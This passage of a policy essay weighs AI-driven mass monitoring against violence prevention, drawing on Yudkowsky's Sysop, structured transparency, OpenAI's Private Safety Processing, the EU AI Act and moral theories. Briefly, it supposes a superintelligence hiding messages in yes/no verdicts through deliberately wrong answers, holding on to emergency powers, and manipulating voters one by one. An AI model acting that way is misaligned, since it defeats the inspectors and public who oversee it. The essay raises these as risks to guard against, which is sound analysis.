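Some attacks require things that are hard to get, and customs officers can use AI to choose which shipments to open, based on the goods' declared value, their origin and how a container could conceal something. Police can also install microphones that recognise gunshots and locate them. The Commission treats both as lawful under the provision on crime prediction, because neither assesses a person solely from a profile.

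These measures work best against attacks that could kill many people, which often depend on explosives or unusual weapons. They do little to stop a man from beating his wife. Monitoring a place can also easily become monitoring the people who live there. If a system rates a street as dangerous and then counts that rating against a resident, the Commission considers this an assessment of that person.

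### Protecting likely victims

Likely victims can receive help without being accused of anything, as in the READI Chicago trial, and they can often supply the most useful facts. Darren Zhou's former girlfriend, who had screenshots of his threats, could have had an alarm, a safe place to stay or a court order against him without anyone reading millions of people's messages.

This protection places some of the burden on the person who has done nothing wrong. She may have to move house or carry a device that reports her location, which is what a violent partner wants to find out. The protection also doesn't help people who don't know they are in danger, such as the children at the dance class in Southport.

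### Stopping an act once it has begun

In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Yudkowsky described a superintelligence that would stop harmful acts as they happened. He called it the Sysop, short for "system operator", because it would serve as an "operating system" for all the matter in the solar system. People could do or request almost anything, but the Sysop would not let them kill anyone or take more than their share of resources.

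He thought a friendly superintelligence would probably set up something like this, for two reasons. If many independent superintelligences each governed their own territory, one of them would eventually attack and absorb everyone who lacked a perfect defence. If every territory had a perfect defence, a cruel ruler could torture the people inside one, and nobody could get in to stop it.

Yudkowsky imagines how the Sysop might treat someone who hates interference. This person can do anything with the matter they control, but if they try to turn it into a laser aimed at your house, they get an "illegal operation" error. Yudkowsky concedes that this is a very human way of picturing it, but he uses it to argue that an all-powerful system need not be meddlesome.

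Like the God Machine, the Sysop wouldn't need long-range forecasts, but it would leave the man's mind alone, so he could still want to burn down the house. Its mistakes would usually do less harm, since someone it wrongly stopped would lose the use of a tool for a moment rather than spend a month in a cell.

But the Sysop would have to observe at least as much as a forecaster. To block the laser, it would have to know what the man is building, where it points and whether anyone lives there. Yudkowsky accepted that the observation would never stop. Even if Earth became a refuge for people who rejected advanced technology, he expected the Sysop to "maintain a presence" there, which he hoped would be unobtrusive. The Sysop would also have to prevent anyone from creating an AI on a home computer to torment it, so the Sysop would need to monitor what every home computer was doing.

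Waiting until an act begins also leaves very little time. A bullet travelling at 400 metres a second crosses a ten-metre room in a fortieth of a second. To stop it after the trigger moved, a system would need machinery already in the room. The power to interfere would therefore have to be in place everywhere, including around people who never do anything wrong, which republican political theorists call domination.

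Yudkowsky answers that humans fear power because evolution made them prone to abuse it, and that a different kind of mind need not share this fault. He treats the Sysop as a means to be judged by its consequences. He writes that if no single entity could be trusted with power, a friendly superintelligence would have to leave many independent civilisations in place.

More limited devices can use the same idea without the domination. Some cars already brake when a pedestrian steps in front of them. The car has to monitor the street, but it doesn't have to transmit what it detects or record who was there. A car designed not to accelerate into a crowd would prevent one kind of attack without forecasting what the driver will do, flagging them or keeping a file on them.

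### Volunteering to be monitored

Pettit's example of a drinker who gives a friend the key to his alcohol cupboard shows that a person can accept interference without being dominated. A man who is afraid of his own temper could let an AI system read his messages and call his sister if he seemed about to do something terrible. He should be able to end the arrangement, though perhaps only with a day's notice, because he may most want to end it when he is most dangerous.

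Some existing schemes are only partly voluntary. ThroughLine, a New Zealand start-up hired by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, connects chatbot users in crisis with 1,600 helplines in 180 countries. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, it is developing a tool that would offer people with violent extremist tendencies a specially trained chatbot and referrals to human help. The user can decline the help, but the chatbot company has to flag the user before offering it.

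ThroughLine's founder, Elliot Taylor, says the company has not decided whether the tool might alert the authorities. People may stop confiding in a helper who reports them. Taylor also warns against simply cutting off a user who discloses a crisis, because then nobody knows about it and the person may still have no support.

Few determined attackers would volunteer for monitoring, and wide participation would make refusal look suspicious. If 95% of a town's residents agreed, the police might investigate the other 5% first. Voluntary monitoring works for people who want help controlling themselves, as long as everyone else can refuse without a penalty.

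### Reading everything and reporting only a verdict

Apart from the Sysop, the gentler measures would all miss a man with no record who needs no special weapon, picks a victim who doesn't suspect him, and never volunteers for anything. If he also keeps his plan to himself, reading everyone's messages won't reveal it either. Monitoring everyone's messages therefore adds most when an attacker reveals his plan only in private, to people who wouldn't report it. It may be possible to find such attackers without anyone learning what everyone else wrote.

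A bomb-sniffing dog can indicate that a bag is safe without revealing private contents such as a Bible, a wig or a letter from a lover. In *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) use the dog as an example of what they call structured transparency. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces predetermined rules about who can know what, when they can know it and what they can do with it.

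Ordinary documents make it difficult to prove one fact without revealing others. A driving licence proves that someone is old enough to enter a bar, but it also shows her name and address. Trask and colleagues call this the *bundling problem*. If the doorman copies the licence, she can't control what he does with the copy, which is the *copy problem*. An inspector appointed to check on the doorman would also see the licence, creating what they call the *recursive oversight problem*.

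Cryptography could make some searches less intrusive. Suppose three substances are harmless separately but dangerous together, and three shops each sell one of them to 10,000 customers a month. The police want the names of people who bought all three. They could demand all three customer lists, but the shops could instead use *secure multi-party computation*, which lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing one another their data. If four people had bought all three substances, the police would receive only those four names.

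| Fact | What the police learn | What each shop learns |
|---|---|---|
| Who bought all three substances | The four names | Nothing |
| Who bought exactly two of them | Nothing | Nothing |
| Who bought only one | Nothing | Its own customers, whom it already knew |
| What else the customers bought | Nothing | Its own sales, which it already knew |

The framework divides the protection into five parts:

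- *Input privacy* means that the computers can compare the lists while keeping them hidden from the other shops and the police.
- *Output privacy* means that the police can't work backwards from the four names to anyone else's purchases. The system would have to limit how often they search, because they could learn about other customers by slightly changing the question each time.
- *Input verification* confirms that each record came from the shop, so an outsider can't add an enemy's name. It can't detect a sale that a dishonest shopkeeper made up.
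- *Output verification* lets an auditor confirm that the computers ran the approved search, without seeing the lists.
- *Flow governance* controls who can change the search. The police, a judge and a privacy regulator might each hold one of three keys, all of which are needed.

The police still have to find out whether the four people are bombers or, say, farmers. Whether the comparison intrudes on the other customers depends on whether unseen processing counts as an intrusion, which is disputed. But it is better than handing the police the lists, because they never receive the other customers' information and so can't misuse it.

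A short program can check whether a name appears on three lists, but recognising a murder plan in private messages takes a system that understands language. Trask and colleagues noted in 2020 that calculating with hidden data requires much more computing or communication between the parties. *Differential privacy*, the best-known mathematical protection, limits how much one person's data can affect a published result, so it works well for statistics about a city. It doesn't suit a system for finding attackers, which has to let one person's data change the result in order to name that person.

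The cryptography also does not restrict what the police may search for. If officials replaced the three substances with three banned books, the shops' lists would stay just as secret and the auditor would still confirm that the computers had run the approved search. Trask and colleagues warn that someone could analyse people's online activity in perfectly encrypted form and use the results to manipulate them. They say designers must always ask whom the flow of information is ideal for. In the example, protection against such misuse depends on the three keys, and a government that appoints both the judge and the regulator effectively holds all of them.

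Publishing the search categories and the number of matches would help, because the public could then see if a search for bombers had widened to include people who only read certain material. But a government that wanted to widen the categories secretly would have a strong reason to stop publishing this information.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI is building a verdict-only system for some of its business customers. Under an arrangement called Zero Data Retention, it doesn't keep their prompts or its models' responses after processing a request. Its older safety checks for these customers examine each interaction separately, so they can miss someone who spreads a harmful project over many innocent-looking requests. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a remedy on 19 August, called Private Safety Processing:

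1. The customer's content stays on the customer's own infrastructure. OpenAI is also developing an option to store it in encrypted form, with keys that only the customer controls.
2. Automated systems analyse related interactions together. They look for patterns such as repeated attempts to get round the safeguards, several accounts working together, or an AI agent that continues after a user tells it to stop.
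3. If they find a risk, OpenAI receives the category of the alert and its severity, but not the prompts or responses.
4. The customer receives the full alert and can investigate it with its own records. To appeal against a decision, it can choose to show OpenAI the relevant content.

Images that may show child sexual abuse are an exception. OpenAI keeps them for human review because the law requires it to report such material.

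Business customers can appeal, but the announcement mentions no appeal for an employee or a patient whose words set off the alert, although that person may have the most to lose. Because the content is hidden from OpenAI's staff, they also can't correct a false alarm by reading the conversation in context, as they do for consumer accounts. Hiding it protects innocent people from curious reviewers, but it also withholds the evidence that would clear them unless the customer shares it.

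Sanchit Vir Gogia, an independent analyst at Greyhound Research, told CBINEWS in *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that the design is feasible but difficult to verify. He added that a system must store some information to detect behaviour over time, and that the work of investigating incidents has moved to customers. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include error rates. OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September 2026, but outsiders would still need to test the system to confirm that the company's staff can't access the content.

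Anthropic had instead required business customers who wanted its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to accept 30 days of data retention, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Retention gives investigators more data to examine if they suspect misuse, but it also gives an insider or a hacker more to steal.

Neither arrangement protects the people whose messages matter most here. According to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*, Zero Data Retention doesn't cover ordinary ChatGPT accounts, free or paid. OpenAI has contractors read some conversations from those accounts to judge the quality of the answers, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*. The company removes names first but admits that some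 personal details may get through. So far, businesses have obtained more privacy than individual users, who have less power to demand it.

### What European law already forbids

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act has prohibited supplying or using an AI system to predict a person's risk of committing a criminal offence if the prediction is based solely on profiling that person or on assessing their personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things such as someone's health, reliability, behaviour or movements.

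The ban doesn't apply to a system that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a criminal activity, if that assessment is already based on "objective and verifiable facts" directly linked to the activity. The Commission's guidelines give examples of where the line falls:

| System | Commission's view |
|---|---|
| Predicts terrorism from age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status | Presumably prohibited |
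| Rates a child as a likely offender because a sibling or friend has a high score | Likely to be prohibited |
| Searches registers, bank transactions, communications and location data, at the request of the police, for likely human traffickers | Prohibited if it meets all the conditions |
| Picks out suspicious behaviour in a crowd, which a person then assesses | Permitted |
| Predicts which areas will have more burglaries | Outside the ban |

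A developer can't avoid the ban by adding one token fact to a profile, because the Commission says any additional element must be real, substantial and meaningful. The ban doesn't cover predictions about companies or administrative offences. The Commission describes its guidelines as non-binding, and the Court of Justice makes the final decision on how to interpret the article.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* stresses that the ban is narrow. The Act generally classes police systems outside the ban as "high-risk" and requires safeguards for them, such as human oversight. It doesn't cover systems used only for national security, but a system also used for policing must comply. The Forum describes OxRec, which Dutch probation officers used about 44,000 times a year to estimate the risk of reoffending. An investigation found that it misjudged the risk in a quarter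 of cases, and the justice ministry told the probation service to change it or stop using it. Despite these errors, OxRec probably isn't a banned system, since it takes account of past offences.

Article 5(1)(d) broadly follows the distinction between forecasting and detection. If a system flags a man because his debts, sleep and messages resemble those of past attackers, it relies on a profile, and the article would prohibit that even if the system were a superintelligence that was right 99% of the time. If the man has written out a plan and bought a weapon, an officer can verify those facts.

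But the article's ban on forecasting from profiles doesn't ban pervasive monitoring, because it doesn't limit how many people's messages a system may read to find such facts. The word "already" suggests that suspicion should come first, while the crowd example suggests that the Commission accepts some scanning of people nobody suspects. Protection for these people's messages would have to come from other laws, including data protection law and the principles that the Court of Justice applied to air passengers.

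### What a superintelligence could add

Governments can already investigate suspects, control explosives and shelter people under threat. A superintelligence could do all of this better, and with enough machinery it could also block harmful acts within a fraction of a second. At least two other options would be new, and both are much less intrusive than the Sysop.

A government could give a personal AI guardian to everyone who wanted one. No government can afford 60 million bodyguards, but copies of an AI might cost little. A woman's guardian would listen to what happened around her, warn her about danger and call for help. It would work for her, not for the police. She would have consented to the listening, but the people she met would not have, so the guardian would have to forget them unless they threatened her.

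A superintelligence could also read messages with full understanding and then forget them. A detective can't choose to forget a diary, and today's simple filters don't understand enough to be reliable. A copy of the AI could read one family's messages inside a sealed computer and report only "plan to kill" or "no plan to kill", and the operators could then erase the copy. This would combine a good investigator's judgement with a report as narrow as the sniffer dog's. If the copy reported "plan to kill", a judge could authorise a person to read the relevant messages, so that the suspect could contest them.

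Somebody would still have to verify that the copy was erased and that nothing else left the computer. Limiting each verdict to "yes" or "no" leaves little room for hidden information, but the answers for 60 million people could still contain up to 60 million bits, or 7.5 megabytes. A superintelligence could try to hide a message in them by deliberately giving some wrong answers. Inspectors could look for this by checking every "yes" and a random sample of the "no" answers, though each check would expose someone's messages to a human reader.

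## Weighing the intrusion against the harm prevented

Even a sealed copy of an AI that answers only "yes" or "no" has to read everyone's messages. If no less intrusive measure would save the same lives, a court would reach the last part of Reed's proportionality test and ask whether those lives are worth what monitoring does to everybody else. The most direct way to answer is to express the lives saved and the effects of monitoring in the same unit and subtract one from the other.

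### A break-even calculation

The unit here is an hour of life. The calculation covers 100,000 people for one year, and every input is an assumption:

| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Killings that would happen without the system (K) | 5 |
| Share of them that the system flags (s) | 99% |
| Share of flagged killings that someone then prevents (e) | 50% |
| Years of life that each victim would lose (L) | 40 |
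| Innocent people flagged (F) | 100 |
| Days of life that each of them loses (D) | 30 |
| Yearly chance that someone turns the system against the population (q) | 1% |
| Loss to each person if that happens (C) | One month, or 730 hours |

A year has about 8,766 hours, so:

Net gain in hours per person = (8,766 × K × s × e × L − 24 × F × D) / 100,000 − q × C

1. The system averts 5 × 0.99 × 0.5 deaths, or about 2.5.
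2. At 40 years each, that saves 99 years of life, or 8.7 hours for each person watched.
3. The false flags cost 3,000 days, or 0.7 hours per person, which leaves about 8 hours.
4. A 1% chance of losing a month costs 7.3 hours, which leaves about 39 minutes.

Those 39 minutes have to cover everything else, including the chilling effect, the loss of trust and the wages of the people who answer the flags. Over a year, that is about six seconds a day. If being watched harms the average person by more than that, the system does more harm than good. With no risk of misuse, the allowance would be about 79 seconds a day.

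The 1% is a guess, but the 5 killings are close to the world average. According to the United Nations' *Peace, justice and strong institutions*, the global homicide rate fell from 5.9 victims per 100,000 people in 2015 to 5.1 in 2024. This rate counts victims rather than killers, so it only roughly matches the number of people to be flagged. The month per person is close to the average time lost in Xinjiang. If the authorities held a million of the region's 13 million Turkic Muslims for a year each, the average loss across all 13 million was 28 days, not counting anyone's fear.

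Economists would usually make this comparison in money. Bognar (2024), in *Trading Off Lives and Livelihoods*, a paper on pandemic lockdowns, explains how they put a price on risk to life. If workers demand an extra $900 a year for a job that adds a one in 10,000 risk of death, they value a statistical life at $9 million. At that value, the deaths averted are worth about $223 a year to each person watched, so an American who would pay $300 a year to be left unwatched would have a reason to vote against the system even if nobody ever misused it. Bognar gives British estimates of $2.1 million to $2.4 million, at which the deaths averted would be worth only $52 to $59 a year per person.

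### Changing the inputs

Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the others:

| Changed assumption | Net gain per person per year |
|---|---|
| None | +0.7 hours |
| 0.9 killings per 100,000 | −6.5 hours |
| 19.3 killings per 100,000 | +25.5 hours |
| Officials prevent only a tenth of flagged killings | −6.3 hours |
| A false flag costs one day | +1.3 hours |
| A false flag costs one year | −7.4 hours |
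| The chance of misuse is 0.1% a year | +7.2 hours |
| The chance of misuse is 3% a year | −14.0 hours |

The two homicide rates are the United Nations' lowest and highest regional figures for 2024, for Eastern and South-Eastern Asia and for Latin America and the Caribbean respectively. In Europe, where the UN Office on Drugs and Crime's *Global Study on Homicide 2023* (2023) puts the rate at 2.2 in 2021, the system would cause a net loss of about 4 hours per person. So the case for monitoring is much stronger in some places than in others. But a country with many murders may also have less trusted police and courts, and so a higher risk of misuse. At the Latin American rate, the gain disappears once that risk reaches about 4.5% a year.

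The estimate of one month lost per person to misuse also assumes that the episode ends. If whoever seized the system could use it to stay in power for 20 years, and each person lost a month in each of those years, the expected loss would be 146 hours per person for every year of risk. For the harm prevented to offset that loss, the homicide rate would have to be about 85 per 100,000, more than four times the Latin American figure.

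The comparison also has to account for what would have happened without the monitoring. *The teleological account of proportional surveillance* (Thomsen, 2019) describes a city that installs cameras during riots. Crime falls, but it would have fallen further without the cameras, because the mood was already improving and people resented them. The same correction applies to killings that gentler measures would stop. In the previous section's example, gentler measures would have stopped 400 of the 980 killings that monitoring prevented. Subtracting the same proportion here reduces the 8.7 hours to 5.1 and brings the total to about 3 hours below zero.

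### Assaults and catastrophes

Killings are only a small part of violence. The hypothetical assault system from the beginning of this discussion flagged 80% of future attackers and 10% of everyone else. In a population of 100,000 with 1,000 future assaults, it would flag 800 of the attackers. If officials prevented half of those assaults, and each assault harms its victim as much as losing three months of life, the benefit would be 8.8 hours per person in the population, about as much as from preventing the killings. But the system would also wrongly flag 9,900 people. If each of them loses 30 days, the average loss across the population is 71 hours per person. If each loses only one day to a visit, it is 2.4 hours. Including assaults therefore strengthens the case for monitoring only if officials respond to most flags gently.

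Terrorist attacks of the usual size add little to the total, because the homicide figures already include them. Our World in Data's *Homicides* (2025) reproduces the UN definition, which counts terrorist killings as intentional homicides. Homicide is also the larger problem in an ordinary year. UNODC's *Fifty-two people lost their lives to homicide globally every hour in 2021* reports that homicide killed more people in 2021 than armed conflict and terrorism combined.

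Attacks much worse than any on record could change the result. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance each year that somebody releases an engineered disease that kills a tenth of the population. That is an average of 10 deaths per 100,000 people a year, twice the assumed number of killings. If monitoring prevented half of them, it would add another 17.5 hours per person, and the balance would be comfortably positive. But nobody knows whether the chance is one in 1,000 or one in 100,000, and at the lower figure the gain is about 11 minutes. The result therefore depends heavily on the small probabilities of catastrophe and of misuse, and there is hardly any data on either.

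### Accepting the sum

Consequentialists, who judge an act by its outcomes, would accept the calculation if its inputs were right. They can point out that the system averts 1,485 deaths a year in the imaginary country of 60 million adults, so a government that rejects it lets those people die, even if nobody can name them. Thomsen proposes a test under which surveillance is proportionate if it does at least as much good as bad. The test doesn't specify what counts as good, so it can include lost autonomy as well as lost life.

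A surplus of 39 minutes meets this test, but it is tiny compared with the uncertainty in the inputs. Macnish (2015), in *An Eye for an Eye*, would treat such cases as disproportionate, because no one can measure the harms precisely and the rule is meant to guard against them. Thomsen objects that the benefits are just as real, and that always avoiding a possible net loss would be extreme caution. Bognar keeps cost-benefit analysis but adds a presumption in favour of liberty, so a government may choose the less restrictive of two policies even if that policy does slightly more harm overall. This seems a sensible way to handle 39 minutes, though it does not specify how large a surplus would overcome the presumption.

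On this view, a superintelligence that valued autonomy would count the hours in which people can pursue their own aims, including the hours that murder victims lose. It would monitor places where violence was common and misuse unlikely, which would exclude most of Europe. It would also have to account for the chance that its judgement was faulty or that somebody would take control of it, and it might not be the best judge of either.

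### Refusing to trade

Rights theorists deny that six seconds from one person can be weighed against 40 years from another. *Whatever Works Proportionality as a Constitutional Doctrine* (2020) summarises their complaint that when courts balance rights against public aims, they put both on a single scale and turn rights into ordinary interests. If people have a right not to have their messages read without cause, the number of lives saved doesn't cancel it, just as a hospital can't take one healthy man's organs to save five patients.

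Rønn and Lippert-Rasmussen (2020), in *Out of Proportion?*, offer a version that still allows some weighing. They first ask who is responsible for the threat. A man planning a bombing has no complaint if the police read the messages that would reveal the plot, but his neighbour does. They then ask whether the intrusion on innocent people is intended. Suppose police tracking one known plotter can't avoid collecting the personal details of 10,000 other people, which they don't want. A second programme collects the same details about 10,000 people to look for signs of radicalisation. The two intrude equally, but Rønn and Lippert-Rasmussen think the second needs a larger benefit to justify it because it intrudes on innocent people on purpose, as pervasive monitoring does.

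They express the difference as a multiplier, N, for how many times worse an intended harm to innocent people is than the same harm as a side effect. Suppose that having one's messages read for a year as a side effect is as bad as losing one hour. If N is 10, having them read intentionally is as bad as losing 10 hours. That exceeds the 8 hours that the system gained before accounting for the risk of misuse, so its harm outweighs its benefit even if nobody abuses it.

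Rønn and Lippert-Rasmussen give no figure for N, but argue that it is large because many people think an army may sometimes kill civilians as a side effect of bombing a factory but almost never on purpose. They accept that surveillance does much less harm than bombing, but see no reason why N should differ. Minor intrusions may be different, however. A guard who searches every bag at a museum entrance searches innocent people on purpose, and few visitors think this needs an extraordinary justification. But visitors can leave the bag at home or skip the museum, while nobody could avoid the system without giving up messages.

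Rights theorists also face a difficulty about numbers. If small intrusions on many people don't add up, then together they can't be worse than a murder. To reject monitoring, a rights theorist has to claim that each intrusion is wrong by itself, whatever it would prevent. That claim is hard to defend when a system could stop a million deaths by reading a few harmless messages, so most rights theorists allow exceptions in an extreme emergency, and then have to decide how many deaths count as one.

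SURVEILLE, an EU research project, combined the two approaches. It scored surveillance methods for usefulness and for intrusion on fundamental rights, and compared the scores. SURVEILLE's *D4.10 Synthesis report from WP4* also holds that some methods intrude so severely that they are legally impermissible. A superintelligence that respected rights in this way would read a person's messages only if it had evidence against them. Outside an emergency, it would accept the 1,485 deaths it could have prevented.

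### The strongest complaint

Contractualists ask whether a rule could be justified to each person it affects. The philosopher Thomas Scanlon, who developed the view, imagines a technician getting painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room during the World Cup. The only way to rescue him is to interrupt the match for 15 minutes, which would disappoint millions of viewers. Scanlon would interrupt the match, because no single viewer's complaint is nearly as strong as the technician's, and the viewers can't add theirs together.

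This reasoning seems to favour monitoring. The murder victim loses 40 years of life, while a watched person who never gets flagged might lose the equivalent of a few hours. John and Curran (2021), who defend a contractualist case for lockdown, say that missing a morning coffee is too minor to count when lives are at stake. If being watched by a machine is equally minor, the victim's complaint outweighs those of the watched, even if there are a billion of them. The critic of monitoring has to show that being watched is more serious than that, or appeal to the people who lose much more, such as an innocent woman whom a corrupted system sends to a camp for ten years. Her complaint is serious enough to weigh against the victim's, and many contractualists accept that the number of people matters when complaints are of similar weight.

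The answer also depends on when people make their complaints. Before anyone knows who will die, each person can complain only about a risk. If everyone runs the same risk, each person gains the equivalent of 8.7 hours a year from the system, less their share of its burdens, which is the same calculation a consequentialist would make. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that judging risks beforehand threatens to make contractualism agree with utilitarianism in practice. Rüger argues that contractualists shouldn't adopt this approach, at least in the version that the philosopher Johann Frick defends, and should instead amend the approach that considers how people actually fare.

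People's risks differ widely. Suppose a woman's violent partner has a 1% chance of killing her this year. A system that halved this risk would be worth about 72 days of life to her, compared with 8.7 hours for the average person and perhaps a few minutes for someone who lives alone in a quiet village. Contractualism gives her claim priority, which seems right. Her priority is also a reason to protect her directly before reading the villager's messages.

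Bognar doubts that contractualists can handle small burdens that recur. In his example, a strict lockdown takes 0.1 units of well-being from each young person every year for 49 years, or 4.9 in all, while under a lax one each old person loses 5 at once. If contractualists ignore the yearly losses because each is trivial beside death, they ignore a total almost as large as the loss they are preventing. But if they add the losses up, they let harms they called irrelevant outweigh a grave one. Monitoring is also a recurring burden. If it took 1% of the value of every year, someone would lose the equivalent of about seven months over 60 years, which is far less than a victim loses but too much to call trivial. Bognar also worries more broadly that contractualism tends to favour restrictive policies because it ranks lives so far above everything else.

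*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that victims of useful but risky practices ought to receive reasonable compensation, which would include people the system wrongly flags. It objects to judging risks only in advance because that approach seems to imply that nobody owes these people anything if the rule was fair to them beforehand. In the example, 100 people lose 30 days each so that 100,000 people can be safer. Shared equally, that loss would be about 43 minutes per person, so a population that gained from the system could afford to compensate them.

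A superintelligence guided by contractualism would start with the people in most danger and keep the burden on each watched person as light as it could. If only full monitoring would save the people in most danger, it would probably monitor everyone, provided it could rule out the severe harms of misuse.

### Power that nobody can check

Republican political theorists would reject the last step of the calculation. It treats misuse as a 1% chance each year of losing a month, which suggests that people lose nothing in the other 99 years out of 100. To a republican, people are subject to a power they can't control in all 100 years. Reducing the chance of misuse to 0.01% would leave people just as dependent on the watcher.

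But republicans also object to a violent husband's power over his wife, and they can't easily say how much unaccountable power is worth accepting to end it.

Of the four views, the republican view would require the most restraint from a superintelligence. A superintelligence that accepted it would refuse to watch everyone on its own authority, even if it was sure that the monitoring would save lives. It could offer its help to a legislature, and it would want people to be able to overrule it even when it thought they were wrong.

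### Where severity changes the answer

The four views mostly agree about the least serious harms, and on any of them a superintelligence would leave theft to the ordinary police. Suppose that a theft harms its victim as much as losing one day of life. To do as much good as averting the 2.5 deaths, the system would have to prevent about 36,000 thefts a year per 100,000 people, or more than one for every three residents.

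Moral theories diverge over the most serious harms. *An Unexceptional Theory of Morally Proportional Surveillance in Exceptional Circumstances* argues that the usual moral rules apply in emergencies, with larger goods and bads at stake. On that view, the case for monitoring grows steadily as weapons get more dangerous. Many rights theorists instead think a right holds until the harm at stake passes a threshold. Rønn and Lippert-Rasmussen accept that mass surveillance might be proportionate in an extreme emergency, but think ordinary conditions are quite different. For contractualists, a single death already grounds about the strongest complaint a person can have, so a catastrophe matters mainly because it adds many equally strong complaints.

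Republicans have reason to worry that emergency powers will outlast the emergency, a risk the others can overlook. In the Roman republic, a dictator appointed to deal with a crisis was supposed to give up power within six months, but Julius Caesar became dictator for life. A superintelligence with emergency powers would be at least as well placed as Caesar to keep them, or to keep finding new emergencies that justify them.

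If one person with a laboratory could kill millions, the case for watching everyone would be strong on nearly every view, but it would only support looking for that kind of attack, not every kind of violence. A system that looked only for people trying to make a dangerous pathogen might provide most of the extra 17.5 hours with far fewer flags. Monitoring sales of equipment and genetic material might provide some of that time without reading any messages.

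### What a vote can authorise

Suppose 70% of the country's 60 million adults vote for monitoring after an honest debate. The vote gives the system a legal basis. It also shows that most adults think preventing the harm is worth the intrusion, and they know better than any economist what being watched would mean to them. But the other 18 million have not consented, and the majority can't consent for them.

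Majorities impose taxes and speed limits on people who voted against them, and few people think this is wrong. Monitoring is harder to justify in the same way because it can affect the next vote. Its opponents have to organise, raise money and argue while being watched by the system they want to abolish. A superintelligence that could predict each voter's doubts could also persuade voters one by one, and a majority won that way would be weak evidence of what voters wanted. A superintelligence that valued autonomy would have to stay out of the campaign or limit itself to answering questions in public.

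Monitoring people in secret is even worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes officials who can either remove hazardous waste in secret or warn the public first. More people will get hurt if the officials give a warning, because a few will climb the barriers to look, but contractualists still think the officials must give it. People have reason not to want officials to decide that the public can't be trusted with important information. The same argument applies equally to a government that keeps its monitoring secret to prevent a chilling effect.

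The encyclopedia's example of a person who refuses is Jeb, an Amish farmer who wants none of the benefits of modern life but lives under a flight path and is killed by falling debris. One answer is that Jeb benefits from a general rule that leaves everyone free to live as they choose, even though some people choose to fly. Supporters of monitoring can't use that answer so easily, because their rule limits that freedom. They can argue instead that the refuser benefits directly, since the system would also stop anyone who was about to kill him.

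Someone who objects to the monitoring could reply that he prefers the risk. A government can't exempt him, because attackers would claim the exemption too. But it owes him a public account of what the system looks for, a way to contest a flag, compensation if the flag is wrong, and a binding promise that nobody will use his data for anything else. It might also let regions vote to stay outside the system if they accept the extra risk. People who object could then move there, though that is a lot to ask of someone who has done nothing wrong.

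### Whether the choice could be reversed

A country that rejects monitoring can adopt it later, but a country that adopts it may not be able to fully reverse the decision. Parliament can switch the system off, but it can't be sure that nobody kept a copy of the data, and officials who have relied on the system for 20 years may no longer know how to investigate a murder without it. After a shutdown, people would also ask the government after each killing why it had let the victim die.

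This is a good reason to wait, but on the assumptions above, each year of delay causes 1,485 more deaths in the imaginary country, and those deaths are irreversible. Whether to wait depends on how quickly people could learn something that would change their decision.

A trial could provide part of the answer. Suppose a region of one million adults agrees to five years of monitoring, after which the system stops unless residents vote to renew it. The region would expect about 250 killings in that time without the system and about 126 with it, a difference too large to attribute to chance if comparable regions saw no fall. Surveys could measure the effect on trust and speech. But if the yearly chance of misuse is 1%, there is a 95% chance that none would occur during the trial. The trial would therefore give a fairly good estimate of how many lives the system saves, but very little information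 about the risk of misuse, which accounts for most of the expected harm from monitoring.
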